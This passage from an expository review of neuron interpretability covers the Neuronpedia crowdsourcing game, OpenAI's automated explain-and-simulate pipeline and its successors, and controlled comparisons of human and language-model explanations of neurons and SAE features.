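Geva and colleagues independently checked one of the general findings. The students mostly found shallow patterns in layers 1 to 9, such as prefixes ending in "substitutes", and more semantic ones in layers 10 to 16, such as television shows. If this is right, the last word should matter less in the upper layers. To test this, the researchers took 1,600 other randomly chosen neurons, deleted the first, last or a random token from each neuron's top 50 examples, and measured the change in activation. Deleting the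 last token had less effect in the upper layers, so the students' reading was good enough to show a real difference between layers, even if some of their individual labels were wrong.

### The Neuronpedia game

In the summer of 2023, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, made it possible for anyone with a web browser to do the same kind of work. His site, Neuronpedia, began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small and used data and code from OpenAI. Within about three weeks he had turned it into a word-association game. Each puzzle was a neuron, and its top-activating examples were the clues. Players could vote for an existing explanation, which at first was usually written by GPT-4, or write a new one. A language model then scored each new explanation with OpenAI's simulation method. The first campaign covered layer 6.

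Lin wanted a Wikipedia for neurons that people could contribute to without technical knowledge, and he hoped the game would interest the public in AI safety. He imagined millions of people solving neurons every day the way they solve crosswords. Lin recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that he also hoped to use the explanations to fine-tune models that could explain neurons accurately.

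On the project's Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a visitor asked why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 was already doing so, but its explanations weren't great, so he wanted human help.

Writing explanations was free, but Lin paid about $0.24 of his own money to score each one, so he limited each player to three new explanations a day. He soon raised the limit to ten. If a hundred players had used their full allowance, he would have paid $240 a day. One player offered to continue past the limit without automatic scores. Another asked to submit explanations that would be scored later, perhaps only after other players had voted for them, and Lin proposed a list where players could queue drafts.

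Lin kept adding to the game, which became a role-playing adventure with pixel art, leaderboards and a shop that sold hats for the player's pet. In a new "Dig Mode", players checked existing explanations. Checking may be easier than writing, but in *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues describe existing crowdsourced evaluations of neuron explanations as noisy and costly. They also say that these evaluations typically show people only the inputs with the highest activations. People who see only those inputs cannot tell when an explanation is too broad.

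Players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the test period. Later counts differ. A progress update on Manifund gives about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 verifications, while Lin, in 2025, counted over 10,000 "user-submitted" explanations. Perhaps the larger figure includes explanations by GPT-4. At $0.24 each, scoring 10,000 explanations would have cost about $2,400, nearly all of the $2,500 that the project received through Manifund in 2023.

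According to Lin, half of the players' explanations scored higher than GPT-4's. This is encouraging but weak evidence that people explain neurons better. Players could see GPT-4's explanation before they wrote their own, so they could start from it and improve it. They could also vote for it when they had nothing better, which kept explanations likely to score lower out of the count. Players could also submit more than one answer. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one player apologises for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasing would score best, and another resubmitted a slightly worse answer because the first had not registered as beating GPT.

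Players often complained about the scoring, reporting correct answers with very low scores and incorrect ones from GPT with high scores. Lin gave the example of a neuron whose top examples are "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation would be a cat with a colour before it, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. This may be partly because the simulator worked from the top-activating texts, where the broader explanation would cause no false alarms.

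Polysemantic neurons frustrated players more than anything else. One wrote, "This neuron is a polysemantic mess", and another could find no link between "shalt thou" and "comes". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose data the site used, suggested a button for marking such neurons. Lin considered asking for "or" explanations, such as "cat or tomato or purple", but a neuron with four or five meanings would need an unwieldy sentence, and players could submit the same meanings in a different order. Separate explanations for each meaning would compete for votes, even though all of them might be right. Annotators following Geva and colleagues' instructions could instead list each pattern and the texts it covered.

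When he announced the game, Lin listed ten ways in which it could fail:

- too few people might care about AI safety
- neurons might be the wrong unit
- even the best human explanations might not be good
- the scoring might be bad and impossible to improve
- the game might not be engaging enough
- it might have too many bugs
- the money might run out
- AI companies might shut it down with copyright claims
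- abusive users or spam might overwhelm it
- it might come too late to stop a misaligned AI

Several of these worries proved reasonable. Lin named the scoring and polysemantic neurons among the game's biggest flaws, and by February 2024 he had spent all his earlier grants and was paying for the site himself. Researchers who tried the game also told him that directions in the model's activations would be better units than neurons. That question is still open. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which weakens one argument for studying directions instead of neurons.

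Lin closed the game in early 2024. He said that it served only one part of one research question and that he wanted the site to be useful to more researchers. Money, he said, was not the main reason. He and Joseph Bloom, who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, had already put up pages for about 295,000 SAE features, and Neuronpedia became a research platform for looking up and testing such features. By March 2025 it held more than 50 million explanations, nearly all of which must have been generated automatically.

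### Guesswork and expertise

The comments suggest that players could go beyond naming a theme and propose, test and revise an explanation within a few lines of conversation. In what seems to be a discussion of a single unit, one player proposed that it was active on titles containing "the" or "of". A second player tested this with a new sentence about the computer game Diablo that included "Deckard Cain the Elder". The unit was very weakly active on "the" in that sentence, but the second player couldn't account for "Zeus" and "Majora's Mask" in the existing examples. Someone suggested that the unit might be predicting a title, as in "Zeus the God of Lightning". Names such as "Sun Tzu" and "King Arthur" then activated the unit without any "the".

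Another player wondered whether an apparent sports neuron was really active on words near numbers, since sports reports contain many numbers. After rereading the examples, they decided it was probably about sports, but they didn't explain the remaining texts.

It is hard to say how much of this work an ordinary member of the public could have done. The game's early players came from an online forum with many AI researchers, and some worked on interpretability. Geva and colleagues' students also had a relevant education. OpenAI hired contractors for its comparison with GPT-4, and Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce used an expert annotator. Neither the student survey nor the game gave the same neurons to trained and untrained readers, so any claim about how much training helps is partly guesswork.

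The effect of instructions is easier to see. The students had to tie every pattern to particular texts, so an outsider can still dispute the annotation of the "press" neuron. The players had a short tutorial and a score, and some of them learned which kinds of explanation scored well. Lin admitted that the tutorial led too abruptly into the real puzzles, and planned to start people on easy invented ones. One player advised newcomers that many neurons respond to specific keywords or turns of phrase, while GPT-4's explanations tended to name vague topics or sentiments.

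Technical knowledge helps with oddities in the text. Several players noticed neurons active just after the marker between documents, and wondered whether this meant a change of topic. Nanda pointed out that the tokenizer had split some apostrophes into two unreadable characters. A newcomer could easily have mistaken those characters for the pattern.

Sometimes even an expert can't explain a neuron from the examples. A researcher who was building a similar tool came across a neuron labelled "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings". He thought the label was plainly wrong but couldn't find a better one. Another player suggested that the neuron responds to articles and possessives, and the words after them. Even if that is right, it describes only the neuron's input. The researcher objected that two neurons can be active on similar-looking tokens but play quite different roles,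 depending on what they read from the residual stream and write to it.

Geva and colleagues tested how often a neuron's top examples agree with its output. They converted each neuron's output vector into a ranking of next tokens and compared the highest-ranked token with the one that followed the neuron's top example. For one neuron in layer 15, "part" ranked first, and 92% of its top 50 examples continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". But such neurons are rare. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and they matched at most 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. Random guessing would match 0.0004% of the time, but 3.5% is still far too low for a reader to infer a neuron's output from its top examples.

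A good display can partly make up for a lack of expertise. On Neuronpedia, one commenter corrected a label about measurements after looking at the list of tokens that the labelled component makes more likely. The list included "diameter", "radius" and "circumference", none of which is a unit of measurement.

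## How a language model writes and scores a neuron explanation

The GPT-4 explanations that Neuronpedia's players tried to beat came from a pipeline OpenAI released in May 2023. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the pipeline, which used GPT-2 XL as the subject model and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. Most later automated methods keep this plan and change one part of it.

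### Three steps for every neuron

The first step is to write the explanation. The pipeline finds the excerpts on which the neuron is most active and puts them in a prompt, one token per line, each followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. A few solved examples in the same format come first. GPT-4 then completes the prompt with a short phrase. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that each prompt held five excerpts of 64 tokens, so GPT-4 had to explain the neuron from 320 tokens of text. (The figure of 20 excerpts that Atkinson and Feucht give may be the pool from which the five came.)

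Next comes simulation, in which GPT-4 predicts the activation at each token from the explanation. The pipeline does not simply take the likeliest number. It reads off the probability $p_t(v)$ that GPT-4 assigns to each whole number $v$ from 0 to 10 at token $t$, and averages:

$$s_t = \sum_{v=0}^{10} v\, p_t(v)$$

If GPT-4 puts half its probability on 0 and half on 8, the simulated activation is 4. Running a large model once per token would be slow, so Bills and colleagues designed a prompt that produces the predictions for a whole excerpt in one pass. Choi and colleagues point out that most proprietary models don't provide the probabilities this method requires.

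Finally, the pipeline calculates the simulation score by correlating these values with the real activations. A neuron is inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

They checked the correlation against a more demanding measure, which Atkinson and Feucht set out. It involves running GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones and seeing how much the model's predictions change:

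$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}(m_s(x),\, m(x))\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{JSD}(m_\mu(x),\, m(x))\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ stands for the model's normal predictions on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ for its predictions with the simulated activations, and $m_\mu(x)$ for its predictions with the neuron fixed at its average. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 means that they preserve the predictions no better than the average does. Computing this score for every neuron would have taken a lot of compute, but the correlation was a reasonable stand-in. People also preferred the explanations that scored higher, which makes it less likely that high-scoring explanations worked as a kind of code between the explainer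 and the simulator.

### The scores for GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger subject models.

An explanation can score low because GPT-4 wrote it poorly, because the neuron has no short explanation, or because the simulator misapplied a good one, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. Poor explanations caused some of the low scores, since more capable explainers raised the average and even GPT-4 scored lower than people.

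One experiment suggests that the neurons themselves also contributed to the low scores. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones. After many rounds, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The same explainer and simulator can therefore reach high scores on suitable units. But because the procedure fits each direction to its own explanation, the result is weak evidence that GPT-2 XL uses such directions.

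### Revision by counterexamples

Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed early on that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, and found a neuron that the team called the "don't stop" neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 explains it as "the word 'stop'". The top-activating excerpts would not reveal this mistake, because the neuron is active on "stop" in all of them. An excerpt about a bus stop would reveal it, but the neuron is inactive there, so the excerpt is not included in the prompt.

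GPT-4 can revise its explanation by testing it on additional cases. It first generates sentences that might contradict the explanation. The pipeline runs them through GPT-2 XL and records the neuron's activations, and GPT-4 then rewrites the explanation using the results. A careful human annotator does much the same. Revision raised the scores, but it requires extra runs of both models for every neuron.

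Newer systems revise explanations over more rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives an agent (a language model that can run code) access to the SAE features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it against real activations, measures its accuracy and uses the errors to write a new one. *NeuronScope* uses several agents together to explain polysemantic neurons.

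### What the explainer reads

Lee and colleagues thought the list of tokens and numbers was a poor format, because it takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone and even a person would find it hard to follow. They tried several replacements. One puts brackets around the most active tokens in the excerpt, as in "Please don't [stop] now". Another, called Summary, leaves the excerpt unmarked and lists its most active tokens afterwards. The average prompt shrank from 2,338 tokens to 886 with brackets and 959 with Summary.

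Summary's effect on quality depended on the explainer model. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, Summary raised the average simulation score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating was 4.3 out of 5 with Summary, up from 3.5. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, and neither the scores nor the ratings differed significantly overall. A readable format seems to improve explanations mainly when the explainer is weak, and only to save tokens when it is strong.

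Choi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their explainer, the small and cheap model GPT-4o-mini, wrote worse explanations from lists of pairs than from text with the active tokens between double curly brackets. The result was the same with both simulators they used. *ADAG* (2026), a system that describes groups of units in a model, marks active tokens with the same brackets.

More elaborate prompts have mostly not helped. Choi and colleagues found that one solved example worked better than several, and that asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered scores. In July 2024 the open-source research group EleutherAI reported that step-by-step reasoning about SAE features led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vague explanations.

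The choice of excerpts also affects the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of SAE features written from the top-activating examples with explanations written from examples at all levels of activation. Those written from top-activating examples were concise and specific, but they often failed on texts where the feature was only weakly active. Those written from the full range covered such texts better, though some were so broad that they missed any meaningful pattern. A test that uses only top-activating text would hide this trade-off because it would leave out the weakly activating texts.

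### Many candidates and a cheaper simulator

An explainer can write very different explanations from the same excerpts. The five candidates for the Llama neuron that is active on "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored between 0.01 and 0.86. Choi and colleagues therefore sampled many explanations per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. To get more variety, they changed the number of excerpts in the prompt (between 10 and 20) and the solved example each time.

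In best-of-$k$ sampling, the model writes $k$ candidate explanations and the one with the highest score is kept. As $k$ increases, the average score of the chosen explanation rises quickly at first, then more slowly towards a ceiling. A power law fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the results for up to 50.

The method shifts much of the work from writing explanations to scoring them. For their database of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues sampled 25 explanations for each of the 917,504 neuron directions, almost 23 million in all, and a simulator had to process 25 excerpts for each explanation. A large model with a long prompt would have been far too slow, so they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solely to simulate. Its prompt contains an explanation, such as one about due dates for submissions, and a text, such as "Submissions are due September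 1st", without instructions or solved examples. The model outputs a number from 0 to 10 for each token.

Training such a simulator ideally requires accurate explanations paired with real activations, but finding the accurate ones requires a simulator. Choi and colleagues therefore trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidate explanations for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

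The researchers also fine-tuned the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, on its own best explanations. It wrote 50 for each direction of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers used the simulator to select the best ones, then trained GPT-4o-mini to produce those straight from the excerpts. The fine-tuned explainer did as well with 50 samples as the original would with 150. In a second round, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the same task, and it did slightly better. The published database contains GPT-4o-mini's explanations because the team couldn't spare enough graphics processors to run the Llama explainer.

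The most common scores were around 0.5 or higher in this database, compared with close to zero in most layers of GPT-2 XL. The increase can't all be credited to better explanations, because the subject model, the texts and the simulator had also changed, and the new simulator had been trained on explanations much like the ones it was scoring. When the researchers scored the same explanations for 100 neurons using an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the prompt of Bills and colleagues, the average dropped from 0.61 to 0.38. Some drop is expected because fine-tuning makes a model better at simulation. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could also have learned links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person. It would then give higher scores to explanations that are less useful to people.

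Choosing the best of 25 candidates could also favour one that scored well by chance on the excerpts used. However, the winners' scores on fresh excerpts differed from their original scores by only 0.04 on average.

### Scoring with yes-or-no questions

EleutherAI made scoring cheaper by treating an explanation as a classifier that should separate texts on which the unit is active from texts on which it isn't. A language model can judge this directly, without predicting an activation value for every token.

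In detection, the scoring model reads an explanation and a few excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the unit. EleutherAI tested each SAE feature on 50 excerpts that activated it, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random excerpts that did not. In fuzzing, each excerpt has some tokens marked, either the active ones or others chosen at random, and the model decides whether the marks are right. For the "stop" example, "Please don't [stop] now" would be correct and "[Please] don't stop now" would not.

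Fuzzing and detection reveal different errors. An explanation that names the right tokens but ignores their context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. The opposite can happen when an explanation gets the general topic right but not the tokens.

Detection and fuzzing are much shorter tasks than simulation. For 100 excerpts, Paulo and colleagues count 17,000 input tokens for detection and 19,600 for fuzzing, compared with 104,900 for simulation in a single pass and 496,900 for simulation one token at a time. Weaker models can also do both tasks reliably, which lowers the cost further. The researchers can therefore test an explanation on more text, including text where the unit is only weakly active.

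Fuzzing and detection are cheaper than simulation and do not seem to be worse. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts, and compared the ratings with each automatic score. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for a still cheaper method, which compares numerical summaries of the explanation and the text.

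Both tests, however, often fail to penalise explanations that are too broad because, as with simulation, randomly chosen counterexamples seldom include the words that would cause a false alarm. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only in certain contexts. In detection, the explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a perfect score if none of the 20 random excerpts contains "stop". If all 20 contained it in other contexts, the accuracy averaged over active and inactive excerpts would be 50%. EleutherAI suggested taking the inactive excerpts from features with similar directions, which would provide more near misses.

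It is also unclear how well yes-or-no scoring suits neurons. Paulo and colleagues justify it by noting that SAE features are exactly zero on nearly all text, so whether a feature is active accounts for most of its behaviour. A Llama neuron has a positive or negative activation at nearly every token, so researchers have to decide what counts as active. When they kept only the most active neurons at each token, the neurons' scores improved but remained well below those of SAE features.

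### Descriptions built from the output

All these methods describe the text that activates a unit. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also describe how the unit affects the model's predictions. One feature they analysed is active mainly in sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words related to war in the output. Only the two facts together suggest that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

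Two methods find the words a unit promotes. VocabProj projects the unit's output vector onto the vocabulary, much as Geva and colleagues did with neurons. The projection takes one matrix multiplication and needs no input text. GPT-4o-mini then receives the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked tokens and writes a description. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random prompts, holds the unit at a high activation, and lists the tokens whose logits change the most. It takes longer than VocabProj but measures a real effect on the model.

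Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions matched a unit's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, another language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the unit according to the description. For the output test, a judge read three sets of texts, each written by the model while a different unit was artificially amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Descriptions from top-activating examples generally did better on the input test and output-based descriptions on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests. However, Choi and colleagues' explanations of Llama neurons remained the best on the input test, as one would expect, since their method selects explanations for input-side performance.

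Some units may be explainable only by their effects on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer found no pattern in these, but the feature promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar words. Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects, so a unit that scores low on an input-based test may still be explainable. *ADAG* now uses one prompt for the texts that activate a neuron and another for the continuations it promotes or suppresses.

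### Explainers that read the vector

Some newer methods do not use example texts when explaining a unit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to describe the SAE features of the original. They insert a feature's direction into the copy where a word's vector would normally go, and ask what inputs activate the feature. The copy learns to answer by training on features that already have descriptions on Neuronpedia.

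The explainer's descriptions of features not used in its training scored an average of 0.76 for agreement with the Neuronpedia descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reusing the description of the most similar training feature scored 0.59. The explainer's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the Neuronpedia descriptions. Explainers trained from other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, mostly did no better. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

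These explainers still describe fixed units, each of which needs only one description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also describe fixed units. *SAEExplainer* trains an explainer by showing it which of two descriptions fits the activations better, and *SAEVerbalizer* puts a feature's internal representation into words. These methods may not work on MLP neurons without changes. When Li and colleagues tried vectors from outside the residual stream, the explainers had trouble reproducing the descriptions.

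### Natural language autoencoders

The best-known models that put activations into words in 2026 are natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a model's state at a given token rather than what a neuron does. Anthropic researchers introduced them in May. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) apply them to the entire residual-stream vector at one token and one layer, so each token gets a new description.

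An NLA consists of two modified copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives the vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the vector. Training pushes both to make the recovered vector $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to the original. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

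where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would give 0, and perfect recovery would give 1. Nothing in this objective requires readable text. To get it, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each vector. That gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original style, to reach 0.6 to 0.8.

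In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model then replaced the rabbit rhyme, usually with "mouse" or "house".

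Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets visitors try this on two open models. One NLA covers layer 53 of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other covers layer 41 of a Gemma model with 27 billion. The visitor picks a token and reads the text the NLA produces for it. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B, more than 1.5 million neurons and thousands of attention heads in the first 53 layers could have contributed to that token's vector, and the text does not identify which of them did. An NLA can help someone understand why a model gave a particular answer, but it would not produce a list of what each neuron does, however much text it was run on.

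The texts also sometimes get details wrong, for instance by naming a specific king when the passage mentions only a dynasty, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read them for recurring themes. Anthropic's announcement for a general audience, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the right vector. A false sentence can do that too, if the reconstructor has learned which vector goes with it. The objection resembles the worry that neuron explanations might work as a code, but here the two models train together, which gives a code far more opportunity to develop.

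*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some evidence for each side. The researchers asked the small open model Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as the native language of an essay's author. It was nearly always more accurate when it worked from NLA texts about its own activations than when it worked from the essay, so the texts contain real information. But with long training, the texts lost some useful content even while reconstruction kept improving. For example, they became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem. Adding a reward for true claims made the texts more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague, so the researchers now use it only for a short final phase.

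The improved NLA explains single units even less directly, because its verbaliser receives the vectors from 28 layers at once, along with a summary of the activations at all earlier tokens.

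## Controlled comparisons of human and automated explanations

Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's neuron explanations with human ones. They first used explanations written by researchers, then hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations. OpenAI reported in one sentence of its announcement that even GPT-4 gives worse explanations than humans.

The announcement doesn't report how much worse GPT-4's explanations were than the contractors', or how many neurons the contractors explained. GPT-4's explanations had an average simulation score of about 0.15, so people could have scored much higher and still done poorly. Atkinson and Feucht add that simulators improved with size but had not reached human performance. In 2023, people therefore seem to have been better than models at both writing explanations and predicting activations from them.

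Atkinson and Feucht reported the opposite result in the same year. They tested SASC (Summarize and Score), a method developed mainly at Microsoft Research, on features of BERT, and its explanations scored higher than human ones. In SASC, a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a feature most, then writes new text to fit its summary. The score is how far that text raises the feature's activation above its level on unrelated text. The same model wrote both SASC's explanations and the test text, so it may have had an advantage in working from its own wording.

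### Blind ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Lee and colleagues' study shows how people judge automated explanations when they don't know where each one came from. It did not collect any explanations written by people, so it cannot show whether people or automated methods write better ones.

In Lee and colleagues' study, five of the researchers each rated explanations for one neuron from every layer of GPT-2 XL, for 240 evaluations per explainer. For each neuron, the rater looked at its activations and five explanations, one from each prompt format, then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The researchers did the rating themselves because they thought it needed too much attention and expertise for crowdworkers.

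With GPT-4 as the explainer, the prompt hardly affected the average rating, but ratings for different explanations of the same neuron could vary a lot. Lee and colleagues show a neuron in layer 5 that is active on "amy". Raters gave an average of 4.6 to an explanation that named this word fragment and 2.6 to "adjectives related to texture", which GPT-4 had presumably inferred from words like "creamy". The five explanations of a neuron in layer 42 ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, and the worst came from a different prompt than the layer 5 neuron's worst. Writing several explanations and choosing the best could therefore help a lot, even if the average explanation stayed the same.

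The researchers also calculated simulation scores for neurons chosen in the same way, but the ranking of explainers by these scores differed from the raters' ranking.

| Explainer and prompt | Average rating (1 to 5) | Average simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's prompt | 3.49 | 0.242 |
| GPT-3.5, Summary | 4.31 | 0.293 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's prompt | 4.37 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4, Summary | 4.40 | 0.225 |

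With OpenAI's prompt, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the rating by almost one point but slightly lowered the simulation score. The samples of neurons were not identical, which may explain part of the disagreement. The simulator was also a version of GPT-3.5, so it may have worked better with GPT-3.5's phrasing. Either way, simulation scores do not reliably show which of two explainers a careful reader would prefer.

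The ratings are high partly because Lee and colleagues used only neurons whose published OpenAI explanation had scored above 0.35, a threshold most neurons in GPT-2 XL do not reach. The average of 4.4 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 explained the typical neuron well.

### One expert against 25 attempts

Choi and colleagues directly compared human and automated descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four experts first described several randomly chosen neurons. The expert whose descriptions consistently scored highest then described 100 random neurons from across the model's layers, each in either the positive or the negative direction. This expert, who was one of the researchers, worked from the same top-activating excerpts as the automated explainer and did not see its descriptions.

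The expert could run the simulator on a draft, see its score and revise it. The expert wrote about three drafts per neuron, and the automated explainer, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25 per neuron. Choi and colleagues selected the expert's best description and the explainer's best description by their scores on one set of excerpts, then scored both again on a fresh set.

| Simulator | Automated | Expert | Automated ahead on | p-value |
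|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons | 0.000000004 |
| Prompted Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two kinds of description were equally good on average. These values make it unlikely that the automated explainer's advantage came only from which 100 neurons were sampled. They don't account for the choice of person, because only one took part. That person was picked as the best of four experts, which should have raised the human score, but a fifth expert might have scored higher.

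A gap of 0.06 can be hard to notice when reading the descriptions. For a neuron that is active on text about reinforcement learning, the automated description scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74. Both name terms related to reinforcement learning and then give examples. The expert's examples included general words such as "efficiency" and "training", which may have led the simulator to predict activity where there was none. I expect most readers would accept either description.

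The number of attempts could account for the whole gap. If the scores of possible descriptions of a neuron follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 25 random draws would score about 0.11 higher, on average, than the best of three. The expert could improve on each draft, so three drafts may have been worth more than three random draws. But the experiment can't show whether the expert would still have lost with 25 drafts.

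Both the automated explainer and the simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automated explanations. With the prompted simulator, which had no such training, their lead over the expert's explanations shrank from 0.06 to 0.04. But all the scores fell, and the lead remained 11 or 12% of the expert's score. The simulator's training is therefore probably not the main reason for the lead.

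A third limitation is that most of the scoring excerpts were top-activating ones, so neither the expert nor GPT-4o-mini gained much by describing weaker activations or ruling out false positives. Choi and colleagues later found "bible" neurons that were also active on text unrelated to the Bible. A description that mentioned only the Bible could score well in this comparison and still mislead someone who relied on it. On Neuronpedia, one player similarly criticised a top-scoring explanation as "accurate by overgeneralizing". Nobody knows whether the expert or the model would have done better on a stricter test.

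Choi and colleagues write in their summary that the automated descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's, but in their results section they write that the automated descriptions consistently outperform the expert's. The first claim is easier to defend because the comparison used only simulation scores, which agree only moderately with human ratings, so readers might not notice a gap this small.

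GPT-4o-mini had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had three. That is a realistic comparison for someone who wants to label a whole model, because GPT-4o-mini can write 25 descriptions of every neuron, whereas the expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron to draft three. The result is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o-mini is better than an expert at working out what a set of excerpts has in common.

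### Human and automated explanations of SAE features

EleutherAI ran a smaller comparison in July 2024, using SAE features from GPT-2. Language models explained 350 features, and one of the researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, explained 35. Llama-3 70B then scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing, the two yes-or-no tests. EleutherAI concluded that the models' explanations were similar to the human ones.

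The "similar" result is based on only 35 human explanations, so a modest advantage for either side could easily have gone unnoticed. In the group's later tests on a Gemma model, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. If the GPT-2 scores varied as much, the average for 35 explanations would be uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction.

Paulo was also not trying to maximise the score, whereas Choi and colleagues' expert was. EleutherAI warns that people do not always write explanations to get high fuzzing and detection scores, and that explanations people find good might need a different measure. For example, a person might leave out a minor use of a feature to keep the explanation short, and lose points on the excerpts where that use occurs.

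In the 2025 paper on this work, Paulo and colleagues again report that automated explanations score about as well as a human's. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the researchers had not tuned their prompts for Claude. The tests covered all levels of activation, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per feature, so they avoided one weakness of the contest on Llama neurons. But the non-activating excerpts were chosen at random, and random excerpts seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad.

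### Experts as judges of failed explanations

People can also contribute by finding out which automated explanations are wrong, and why. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to do this for SAE features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Nobody in this study wrote an explanation by hand. Three language models had already explained each of the 16,384 features, and the experts used the explanations, their scores and example texts to put features into five categories:

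- well explained
- missed syntax, where the explanations leave out a surface pattern such as a shared part of a word
- missed context, where they leave out a shared topic or tone
- noisy activation, where the texts have no coherent pattern to explain
- incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary

Incoherent splitting is easy to overlook. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. The explanation of each feature was accurate, and an expert noticed the problem only by reading their examples side by side.

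Each expert spent about two hours labelling and gave 85 to 106 features a final category. A classifier then extended these labels to the rest of the features, using numbers such as each feature's explanation scores and activation statistics. The classifier was not a language model and did not read the texts.

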